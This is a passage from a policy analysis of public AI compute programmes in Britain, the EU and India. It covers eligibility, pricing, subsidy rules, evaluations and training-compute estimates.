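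| AI for science call | Researchers in priority sciences | 200,000 to 1 million |
| AI open access call | Researchers and AI developers from any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Startups | Up to 1 million |

The programme's current page, *AI Research Resource*, lists only Gateway and Rapid Access. UKRI opens the larger routes for limited periods. The Innovator route closed in January 2026 and the open access call in July. A researcher who needs 100,000 GPU-hours when no larger route is open has to wait for the next call.

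Rapid Access is the simplest route. One member of the delivery team checks that the project is in scope, that AIRR would add value to it, and that nobody has raised concerns about the company's compliance information. In its guidance, UKRI (2025) promises access within two months of applying. Renting GPUs from a cloud company takes minutes, but AIRR compute is free.

Companies still have to put in some of their own money, because British subsidy law limits how much of a project the state can pay for. For early research, the compute can make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs. For work closer to a product, the limit is 45%. If the government values 20,000 GPU-hours at £30,000, a small company would have to spend about £13,000 of its own on an early research project, or about £37,000 on developing a product. Salaries can count towards this, so a startup that already has staff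 should be able to meet the requirement fairly easily. Universities don't have to contribute anything.

For larger awards, UKRI uses peer review and a lottery. In the Innovator route, two experts read each proposal, and UKRI sorted the proposals into three tiers, giving the top tier priority. It could then draw lots among the middle tier until the GPU-hours ran out (UKRI, 2025). The lottery makes sense because reviewers can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one but are much less reliable at ranking the good ones.

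The open access call kept the tiers and the lottery but made the applicants do the reviewing. Each one had to assess up to five other proposals, and UKRI would reject anyone who didn't finish on time. To keep applicants from marking down their rivals, UKRI divided the proposals into pools with separate budgets, so that nobody's scores could affect the ranking of their own proposal. The call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, according to *AI open access call* (2026). That is enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest, and about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

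Like NAIRR, these routes favour people who already have some compute. Applicants to the open access call were judged partly on their previous use of GPUs. Applicants to an earlier pilot call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, were asked for evidence that a lack of compute was holding them back, "not expertise". Gateway partly offsets this by letting newcomers use 10,000 GPU-hours to test code before applying for more. Those hours are enough to train Pythia-6.9B once with a well-tuned setup. UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have had a Gateway award. Anyone who hadn't would spend the first month proving that their project worked before getting the rest of their hours.

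No published route is only for government users. Health service bodies and public research laboratories could apply to the Innovator route, and the open access call was open to the public sector in general. The government can also get compute more directly, because UKRI and BIST can pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority projects or "urgent national requirements". This could be useful in an emergency, but the guidance doesn't define what counts as one.

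The checks on users go a little further than NAIRR's. Applicants to the open access call had to name everyone who would use the machine and answer questions on "trusted research", the British term for protecting research from misuse, including by hostile states. Reviewers also scored applicants' plans for managing ethical risks. But the reviewers were other applicants, most of whom were probably experts in fields like fusion or materials science rather than in the dangers of AI.

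### The offer to startups

Sovereign AI is a £500 million government fund that buys shares in British AI startups, usually investing £1 million to £10 million in each. It can also offer them compute, quick visas and government contracts. Its first investment went to Callosum, which is developing infrastructure for running AI across different kinds of chips. Six other startups received time on AIRR, including the biology company Prima Mente and the cloud company Doubleword, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches £500m Sovereign AI fund to back drug discovery*.

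A startup doesn't have to sell shares to the government to get compute, as those six companies show. The fund judges applicants on their importance to British capability, growth plans, research quality and need for compute. Its preferred areas include new kinds of models, health, scientific discovery, "trust & assurance" and technology with both civilian and military uses. The fund also does due diligence on each company, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

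Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* describes the machines as "previously reserved for frontier research". This is a little misleading, since small companies could already apply through Rapid Access. Sovereign AI changed the scale, offering a startup up to fifty times the Rapid Access limit.

The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* presents a million GPU-hours as enough to help train "state of the art AI models". That could well be true for a specialised model, such as one for biology, but it isn't for a general-purpose language model. The award provides only a seventh of the compute set as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which frontier developers now far exceed.

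Startups asked for much more than the fund could give. In its first three months, the compute offer drew over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would supply 48 million in a year if it ran without interruption. The fund responded in June by doubling the compute available to startups, and it has since closed the round. As with NAIRR, the hours requested probably exceed the hours needed.

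### What the evaluation found

In November 2026, the government published an evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. Its contract, worth about £265,000, ran from February 2025 to March 2026, according to the government's register of contracts (Contracts Finder, 2025). The consultants looked at how the government had set up the machines, who had used them, and what users said in a survey.

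As Salmon reports, London Economics judged the first stage a clear success and called the speed of its set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The vast majority of users who answered the survey said the benefits outweighed the time and resources it took to get access. About two-fifths of users said access had led to a new innovation, product or service.

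The praise for the set-up seems fair. Isambard-AI formally launched in July 2025, and it would be hard to run 414 university projects if the machines didn't work. The survey results are much weaker evidence because they are users' own reports, and people who got free compute have good reason to speak well of it, especially if they hope to get more. "Innovation" is also a broad word that could mean a new cancer drug or slightly better code.

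A bigger problem is that the survey can't show what users would have done without AIRR. Some would have rented GPUs, used their university's own cluster or run a smaller version of the same experiment. The natural comparison is with refused applicants, but Salmon doesn't mention one in his account of the evaluation. Even that comparison could mislead, because successful applicants probably had better projects to begin with.

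The lottery could avoid this problem. When UKRI draws lots among proposals that reviewers have put in the same tier, the winners and losers should be similar on average. If the winners then publish more or create more products, the compute is probably the reason. Innovator projects didn't start until February or March 2026, just as the evaluation contract was ending, so it was too early for London Economics to use this method. A later evaluation could use it if UKRI records who lost and follows up with them. This would give better evidence about the value of public compute than the user surveys.

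London Economics also found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied. This is partly because UKRI controls demand by deciding when the large calls open and how many hours they offer. The figures don't include researchers who would have applied to a call that UKRI didn't open. By the end of the study, there were signs that capacity was becoming a constraint, particularly as Sovereign AI began to give hours to startups.

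### Six pounds for every pound

A companion report estimates that Britain's investments in AI compute return £6 for every £1 of public spending. This is the central estimate for AI compute in general, not a measurement of what AIRR has achieved. It can't be based mainly on results, because the machines are too new. London Economics' contract to develop a way of quantifying these benefits ended in March 2026 (Contracts Finder, 2025), eight months after Isambard-AI's launch, whereas a new drug takes a decade or more to reach patients.

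An estimate like this depends on assumptions about how much a scientific discovery will be worth, how much of the credit belongs to the compute rather than to the researchers or their other funding, and how much of the work would have happened anyway. Halving the compute's share of the credit would reduce the estimate from £6 to £3. Salmon's article gives the central estimate but none of these assumptions, so the figure is weak evidence for or against the programme.

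The same consultancy estimated a return of £8.30 per £1 for ARCHER2, a national supercomputer that researchers use mainly for conventional scientific simulations, in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026). The methods probably aren't precise enough to tell the two returns apart, so the difference doesn't show that the government should have bought another ARCHER2 instead.

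### A demand forecast that is too high

BIST published a third report at the same time, in which the consultancy Technopolis estimates how much AI compute Britain needs. According to Salmon, Technopolis puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecasts 1.1 trillion by 2031.

The estimate of current demand is almost certainly wrong. A year has 8,760 hours, so 33 to 40 billion hours would keep 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running nonstop. That is about a quarter of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, and more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

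Britain has far fewer than four million H100s. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* puts the country's share of the world's computing power at about 3%, or 1.8 gigawatts. Three percent of 17.1 million chips is about 500,000. Britain also has too little power capacity for four million. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that many would need 5.6 gigawatts. That is three times Britain's total, much of which isn't used for AI.

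The estimate also conflicts with another Technopolis finding, that national programmes meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute. Fifteen percent of 33 billion GPU-hours is about 5 billion a year. Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply at most 57 million, just over 1% of that, and Britain has no other national machines that could come close to supplying the rest.

Technopolis may have made a mistake in scaling up from a survey. This seems more likely than that it counted compute people would like to have as well as compute they use, because national programmes couldn't then be meeting 15% of the total. For *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, Technopolis and London Economics asked users about their present and future needs, and Technopolis acknowledges that the way it invited responses probably overrepresented people who already use national facilities. If the consultants treated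 heavy users as typical, the total could easily be far too high.

The growth rate is more believable than the starting point. Going from 33 or 40 billion hours to 1.1 trillion in about five years means doubling every year, and the leading AI supercomputers have been growing faster than that. A planner could reasonably use the growth rate but not the totals.

The survey also found that almost half of users rely on local or private clusters, and that companies make heavy use of commercial clouds. National facilities account for just under a third of usage among academics, so AIRR matters a lot to universities, but most of their AI work happens elsewhere.

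Technopolis also searched five years of academic publications and found that references to AI grew fastest in arts and humanities, by more than 200%. It concludes that future demand for compute will be spread across many subjects. This doesn't follow, because a historian can write about AI or use a chatbot every day without needing time on a supercomputer.

### A research facility or a tool for building companies

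AIRR began with two university machines, and universities have been its main users. Sovereign AI, by contrast, wants Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and treats compute as one of several ways to help British companies grow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, interviewed policymakers and experts in several countries and found that public compute programmes have become more prominent as governments have come to see AI as an industrial priority, a shift that AIRR illustrates.

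Both purposes are reasonable, but they conflict now that the machines have no spare capacity. Digital Watch reports that the startup offer was originally worth around £20 million a year. At £1.50 per GPU-hour, close to the $2 assumed earlier, that would be about 13 million hours. After the doubling it would be about 27 million, more than half of Isambard-AI's maximum. If the government values an hour at twice as much, the share falls to a little over a quarter. Either estimate would exceed the 8 million hours in the open access call, although researchers also get hours through the other routes. The government could settle the question by publishing how many hours each group uses.

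The case for giving so much compute to startups is that they can turn research into something people use, and create jobs and tax revenue. Where Sovereign AI owns shares, taxpayers also gain directly if the company succeeds. This argument is weaker for companies that receive compute without selling any shares, because they keep all the profits and could sell the business to a foreign buyer a year later. Research has wider benefits because others can build on it, whereas startups usually keep their best results to themselves. NAIRR requires open results, but the guidance for AIRR's open access call has no similar rule.

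Giving compute to startups probably won't do much to reduce the concentration of capability at the frontier. The Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain "cannot and should not" try to compete in training the most advanced models, because it lacks the money, land and energy. The size of Sovereign AI's awards supports this view, since a startup with a million GPU-hours can't challenge OpenAI. Such a startup might still find a cheaper way to train models or lead in a specialised field, and the fund's stated interest in efficient methods suggests it understands this.

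The planned expansion would ease the conflict, but other users will want the new capacity too. The government's *Compute Evidence Annex* estimates that public-sector demand alone could reach 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, twenty times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. Meeting that demand would use all the power of an AIRR twenty times its original size, leaving nothing for universities or startups. More efficient chips will help by providing more compute from the same electricity, but the government will still have to choose between users.

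### How much goes to safety research

Safety research doesn't fit neatly into either purpose. The open access call had six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A team that wanted to study deception in language models could have applied under AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms and software tools, but it would have competed with projects much closer to the call's aims. Sovereign AI lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" among its five priority sectors, but it looks for companies that can grow, and an independent group that checks other companies' claims may have no product to sell.

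There seems to be no public figure for how much of AIRR has gone to safety research or to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. This is strange, because the evaluation contract listed "safer AI" among the programme's objectives, alongside scientific output, a skilled workforce and the adoption of AI. Salmon reports findings on skills and innovation but none on safety.

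The government does support safety in other ways. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, gives grants to outside researchers. Sovereign AI also has up to £100 million to buy new AI products for the public sector, and one of its first four challenges is to develop ways of managing the risks of AI agents. That challenge aims to help organisations adopt agents safely, and the money is for startups and other small companies, so it wouldn't pay for a university to investigate whether a new training method makes models deceptive.

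Reserving some of Isambard-AI for safety research would take fairly little away from other users. Five percent of its maximum is about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough for nearly fifty awards of 50,000 GPU-hours each. The chips are well suited to studying the internals of large open-weight models, but researchers can't use them to study the internals of closed ones.

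## The European Union: AI Factories and gigafactories

The EU shares compute mainly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in Luxembourg that pools EU and national money to buy supercomputers. Small companies can get free time on these machines within days, much faster than through Britain's AIRR. EuroHPC is also trying to get private consortia to build up to seven far larger sites, called gigafactories, by promising that governments will buy some of their compute. Bidding was still open in early December 2026.

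### How countries share the machines

EuroHPC dates from 2018. Its board includes the European Commission, 37 participating countries and three private members, according to *High-Performance Computing* (2026), an EU presentation. The EU and the host country split the cost of each supercomputer and the computing time on it. EuroHPC awards the EU's share of the time to applicants from across Europe, so a startup in Latvia can use a machine in Finland without Latvia buying one. Applicants from some countries outside the EU, including Britain, Israel and Tunisia, also qualify for time on machines bought before 2020, according to EuroHPC JU.

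EuroHPC has bought 12 supercomputers so far. JUPITER, in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the gigafactories. That is more than four times the size of Isambard-AI. JUPITER is among the ten most powerful machines in the public rankings, and a second system of its class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)). Total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories is around €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the EU presentation.

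### What an AI Factory offers besides chips

An AI Factory is a supercomputer suited to AI with a support organisation around it. The EU has set up 19 of them, along with 13 "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. Antennas help local users get access to a large machine elsewhere rather than hosting their own. The Commission intends them to widen regional access, The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports. Together the factories and antennas have raised €2.6 billion, which pays for 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade. The EU expects its AI computing capacity to grow fivefold as a result, but some of the machines were still in preparation in March 2026.

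Besides GPU time, a factory can offer datasets, training, programming help and advice on which machine to use. Factories specialise in particular industries, such as health, manufacturing, finance or farming. A separate project, MINERVA, gives users technical support with AI, and another, FFplus, funds small companies to try out ideas on supercomputers.

This help matters because skilled people are often scarcer than chips, as American researchers told Gelles and colleagues. A company with a good dataset but no experience with supercomputers would get very little from 10,000 GPU-hours alone. The quality of the support probably varies from site to site. In April 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) invited bids for a project, with an indicative budget of €25 million, to create common service standards across the factories and connect their data labs.

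### How a startup gets time

A startup can choose between three routes, depending on how much compute it needs. Playground, the smallest, is for newcomers who want to try out a machine. They get access within two working days and a limited allocation for one to three months.

The next route, Fast Lane, offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours to companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency, says that applicants have to show clearly what they need and that the factory gives them technical support. Approval takes four working days, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. The hours last for up to three months, so using all of them would take about 23 GPUs running day and night.

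A company that needs more than 50,000 hours has to use the Large Scale route, which offers allocations for 3, 6 or 12 months. A selection group assesses applications after each of the two monthly cut-off dates. Playground and Fast Lane have no cut-off dates.

Rapid Access, Britain's nearest equivalent to Fast Lane, offers less than half as many hours and promises access within two months. EuroHPC's four working days aren't long enough for outside experts to judge a project's quality, or for a thorough check of who is behind it. For awards of this size, it's probably sensible to accept a few weak projects in exchange for a fast answer, because a startup can easily change its plans or run out of money while it waits for a decision.

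All three routes are free for startups and other small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the EU defines as having fewer than 250 employees and finances below set limits. Larger companies can pay for what they use. This rule directs the subsidy to companies that need it, but a European AI developer that grows large enough to challenge the American ones will lose its free access. In return for computing time, users have to acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, help publicise the results and write a final report.

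### Researchers and safety work

Scientists use a different route, called AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. It is open to universities, research institutes, public authorities, and companies in EU-funded joint projects. AI has to be a core part of the research. Access is free and lasts 12 months, but applicants must wait for a cut-off date and then about a month for peer review. Scientists can also use EuroHPC's older routes, which support conventional simulations as well as AI. On these routes, applicants who only want to test or develop code get access two weeks after a cut-off date, but peer review takes four months for large projects and six for the very largest.

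None of these routes lists safety research as a priority. LUMI's description of the science route mentions an "emphasis on ethical AI", which could cover some safety research. But it lists this alongside machine learning and generative AI in general, so a project on deceptive models would have no obvious advantage over one on translation.

A safety startup with a product to develop could get 50,000 GPU-hours through Fast Lane within about a week, enough for a lot of work on the internals of open-weight models. Independent nonprofits fit the access routes less well. The industrial routes take only applicants from industry, and the science route is mainly for publicly funded research, whereas many safety groups rely on philanthropic grants. EuroHPC could easily fix this by stating that such groups are eligible.

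### What users have built

EuroHPC doesn't seem to publish how many companies have received time through the AI Factories or how many GPU-hours they have used, which makes it hard to tell whether the fast routes work. NAIRR and AIRR do publish counts of projects, but these don't show what the projects achieved.

European researchers used EuroHPC machines to train EuroLLM-22B, an open model with 22 billion weights. The University of Edinburgh describes the model as a resource for researchers, startups and public institutions. At two bytes per weight, it takes 44 gigabytes, so it fits on a single H100. This makes it much easier to study than a model with 400 billion weights, though it's much less capable than the best closed models.

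Another example is Dragon, a family of language models whose first member has 3.6 billion weights. According to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*, its design achieves "leading-model quality" with a third of the usual computing power. The Commission supported the project, so it has an interest in praising it, and a model this small can only compete with other small models. Still, pursuing a design that needs less computing power is more useful for a startup with limited compute than copying a frontier model.

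EuroHPC chose two success stories for its November 2026 webinar on the AI Factories, one from life sciences and one from atmospheric physics (EuroHPC JU, *User Forum Webinar*, 2026). The atmospheric physics speaker, from Oxford University, uses machine learning to improve weather and climate models. His work offers little evidence about whether the factories help startups.

### A competition to train a large open model

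In February 2026, the Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition intended to produce a model closer to the frontier, with at least 400 billion weights. An earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, asked its winners to train models with at least 30 billion weights within a year, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge has one winner, which receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total compute for a year. The winner had to be a consortium led by a private company under European control, with a record of developing models of more than 100 billion weights. It must release the new model's weights and design, comply with the EU AI Act, and use a modular design such as a "mixture of experts" (*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca).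 The Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, whose model should cover all 24 official EU languages (heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*).

Whether 2.5% is enough depends heavily on the design. EuroHPC's total is growing, but suppose it is 40,000 H100-equivalents, including JUPITER's 24,000. Then the prize is 1,000 GPUs for a year, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak. A common rule of thumb for the compute a training run needs is

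6 × weights used per token × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. An ordinary model uses all its weights for every token. With 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, that would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the prize. This is about what Meta used in 2024 for the largest version of Llama 3.1.

A mixture-of-experts model is divided into parts, and each token goes through only a few of them. If the model used 40 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, the same training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the prize. The project is therefore feasible, since EUROPA would have compute left for experiments and for training the finished model to follow instructions.

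The European Commission expects the model "to perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities", which seems optimistic. The number of weights is a poor guide to capability, and Meta released an open model of this size more than two years ago. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 could have supplied EUROPA's year of compute in about five hours. A good open model in 24 languages would still be useful to European companies and public bodies that don't want to depend on an American API. Safety researchers could also study its internals, although most would need someone else to run it for them.

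### The gigafactories

The EU first announced its plan for gigafactories in February 2025. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, and EuroHPC opened the formal competition on 30 July 2026. It plans to choose up to four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
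| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. Across all seven sites, the EU's share is €1 billion in the first phase and up to €4 billion in the second, and national money brings the total to about €10 billion. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors.

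Only the first €1 billion of EU money is committed. The €4 billion and the national money for the second phase both depend on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Most of the "€30 billion" in many headlines is therefore not yet committed.

Only the three large sites have to reach 100,000 chips, and only in the second phase, although *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives that minimum for every site. A medium site in its first phase would be hardly bigger than JUPITER is now. At full size, the seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the smallest of the five leading developers was using in December 2025.

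Even so, the sites would be big enough to train very large models. A single training run on all 100,000 chips at a large site would pass the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about three days.

Governments will buy compute from the sites instead of contributing to building costs. The law behind the scheme allowed either, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The consortium raises the money, an estimated €4 billion to €5 billion per site, and has up to 18 months to get the first phase running. Once the site passes a technical audit, governments buy time on it at an agreed price for five years. The EU's contribution can't exceed 17% of the site's spending on computing equipment. This arrangement puts most of the risk on the builders, since governments don't have to pay for a site that never opens. It also requires the builders to find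 most of their customers elsewhere.

The bidding has gone slowly. In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline from 12 November 2026 to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had bid by then. This isn't strong evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies usually submit large bids at the last moment.

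EuroHPC then moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, to give countries time to commit their share of the money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). In late November it gave bidders for the large sites until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. It aims to open the sites in mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026), so there is now very little room for further delay.

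At least two groups have announced plans to bid for gigafactories. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Spain's consortium wants a large site and includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Multiverse was one of the winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge, so at least one startup that received public compute is now trying to supply it.

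### What small companies would get

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the gigafactories as having "a particular focus on start-ups, scale-ups and SMEs". However, the tender splits the compute that governments will buy between types of service, not types of user. At medium sites, half will initially go to managed platforms, where developers can train and run models without maintaining the machines, and half to ready-made AI services, such as models that users reach through an API. At large sites, the split is 60 to 40.

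The ready-made services are meant particularly for SMEs and public administrations. They include safety guardrails and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act, which would help organisations use AI responsibly but wouldn't fund research into new problems. A startup that wants to train its own model will need the managed platforms. If it needs a large part of the site at once, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

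The AI Factories give SMEs free computing time, whereas for the gigafactories EuroHPC promises access that is "easier and more affordable". Governments could give away the gigafactory time they buy, but they won't have much of it. In the first phase they would spend about €2 billion over five years, which would buy 200 million GPU-hours a year at €2 per hour. That is four times Isambard-AI's maximum, but about a tenth of what the seven sites could supply. The share may be smaller, because the managed services will probably cost more than plain GPU time.

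### Does Europe have enough customers?

The main criticism of the gigafactories is that Europe lacks AI companies and paying customers more than it lacks chips. At the same €2 per hour, private customers would have to spend about €3.5 billion a year to fill the rest of the first-phase sites. Few European AI companies are large enough to sign contracts on this scale.

Open Future, a think tank that works on public digital infrastructure, expects American technology companies to fill the gap. The tender lets bidders count global cloud companies among their main customers. These companies can run their part of a site themselves, and the EU's rules on European control may not apply to the services they sell from it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of Europe's new data-centre space, because a long contract with one of them helps a builder recover its investment sooner. The gigafactories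 could therefore add to the compute of companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

Open Future also questions whether European AI will need sites of this kind. If European companies mostly adapt existing open models or build small specialised ones like Dragon, they won't need 100,000 chips in one place. But they will need a lot of compute for inference if their products succeed, and a gigafactory can be used for both training and inference.

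The Commission argues that Europe can't wait for demand to appear before it builds, because European startups will otherwise build on American clouds and stay there. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called access to compute on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates" (Quartz, 2026). The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026).

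The 80% figure is evidence that Europe is dependent, but not that gigafactories would change this. Their chips will come largely from American companies, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them. A gigafactory could still give Europe control over the building, the data and eventually the software, which bidders must plan to replace with a European version within four years of opening. That control would protect users if an American cloud company cut them off, but the site would still be vulnerable to a ban on exporting new chips.

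The Commission has also tried to limit the role of the cloud companies. Bidders that start with a few large customers must present a plan, with dates, for bringing in more of the European AI industry. They must also screen users across the whole site, including the parts that cloud companies resell. But a plan is easy to write, and an operator with a €4 billion site will find it hard to turn away paying customers.

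Small companies want compute when it's free. FFplus's second call for AI projects reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre that takes part in the project. But FFplus also offers funding, so the response doesn't show how many of those companies would pay for a gigafactory's services. Neither do the 77 early proposals, which came from people who wanted to build gigafactories, not use them.

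The critics are probably right that European customers won't fill the gigafactories at first. For startups and researchers, expanding the AI Factories looks like a safer use of public money, since the machines and ways to use them for free already exist. The case for gigafactories is stronger if Europe wants companies that can train very large models within its borders, because the AI Factories are too small to support such training for long.

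Building in two phases should let governments see whether customers turn up before they spend most of the money. But they will have to decide how much to set aside before they have that evidence, because the EU has to settle its next budget before 2028 and the first gigafactories won't open until the middle of that year. Governments can still hold back individual second-phase contracts.

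## India and China: paying part of the compute bill

India and many Chinese cities leave most GPUs with the companies that own them and pay part of the user's bill. India has a single national scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, while China's cities and provinces issue their own vouchers. Both countries now have many unused chips.

### How India sets the price

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion, according to *Transforming India with AI* (2025) by PIB, the government's press office. That is about $1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar, the rate used here throughout. Compute subsidies account for over 40% of the budget, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bangalore.

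The scheme's original target was 10,000 GPUs. By March 2026 it had 38,231, the minister of state for electronics and IT told parliament (Lokmat Times, 2026). The chips belong to about 15 private companies that the government has "empanelled", meaning they have agreed to supply the scheme at set prices. The agreements last 36 months, with an option for another 12, according to the government's digital services division (NeGD, 2025).

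Providers bid a price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid becomes the scheme's price. Providers that join later must match or undercut it, according to *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) by India's electronics ministry, MeitY. The government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, and the user pays the provider the rest. Bids in the first round averaged ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, which the ministry put at 42% below market prices (Rajya Sabha (2025), a reply to the upper house of parliament).

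The ₹65 per hour that officials usually advertise is an average across all the chips, many of which are much weaker than an H100. The minister in charge gave the subsidised price of an H100 as ₹92, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. That fits the lowest bid of ₹153 in PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), with 40% taken off.

A project that needs 50,000 hours on H100s would cost:

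| | Price per GPU-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Global price, in the government's comparison | $2.50 to $3 | $125,000 to $150,000 |
| Market price assumed earlier | $2 | $100,000 |
| India's lowest bid, without the subsidy | ₹153 ($1.70) | ₹7.65 million ($85,000) |
| India's lowest bid, with the subsidy | ₹92 ($1.02) | ₹4.6 million ($51,000) |

The subsidy saves the user $34,000. The bidding saves another $15,000 compared with a $2 market price. It saves more than the subsidy if the right comparison is the global price PIB gave in March 2025. India may therefore gain as much from bargaining for thousands of small users as from the money it spends. Prices may have fallen slightly since the list came out. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the H100 bid at around ₹140, which would cut the user's share to about $47,000.

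That is still a lot of money for a university group. A small European company can get the same 50,000 hours free through Fast Lane.

### Who qualifies

Researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a journal with a high enough impact factor, according to IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the scheme. Startups need official recognition, experience with AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. Students and government bodies have separate rules. These tests are easy to administer, but they exclude new companies with a good idea and little revenue or funding, the kind that most need a subsidy.

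IndiaAI automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours once it has verified the applicant. Larger requests go to a committee. Applicants submit them between the 1st and the 25th of the month and get an answer on the 10th of the next month, so the wait should be two to six weeks. They then have 30 days to start using the compute.

On paper, this is faster than Britain's Rapid Access. But Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) suggests that bureaucratic hurdles are keeping people away, and notes that the portal had just over 300 users almost a year after its launch. It argues for vouchers that people could spend on any cloud meeting common technical standards, on condition that they release their models and data. Vouchers would be simpler for users, but some startups may prefer to pay full price rather than release their models.

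Other complaints are about the terms. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) quotes a cloud consultant, Abhijeet Kate, who calls a seven-day limit on leases a serious risk for anyone fine-tuning a model. Using 50,000 GPU-hours in a week would take about 300 GPUs. The official price list includes leases of up to a year, so the limit presumably applies only to some users.

### A few large winners

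The scheme has approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours, according to an August 2026 parliamentary reply reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 hours per project, which would be a respectable award in any of the programmes described so far.

But the total almost certainly leaves out the largest users, the organisations the government chose to build national AI models. One of them, the Bangalore startup Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The blog veda.ng, citing Indian press reports, says the allocation was for six months. That comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the official figure for all 237 projects. If Sarvam had used them all on one training run at 40% of the chips' peak speed,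 the run would have used about two and a half times as much compute as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

BharatGen, a nonprofit based at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, received an even larger award. It is to have 13,642 Nvidia GPUs for a year, according to *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support*. Running continuously, they would supply about 120 million GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as Isambard-AI can. The award is worth ₹9.89 billion (Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* listed a total compute subsidy of ₹13.26 billion, so BharatGen would account for about three quarters of that total if its whole award counts as compute.

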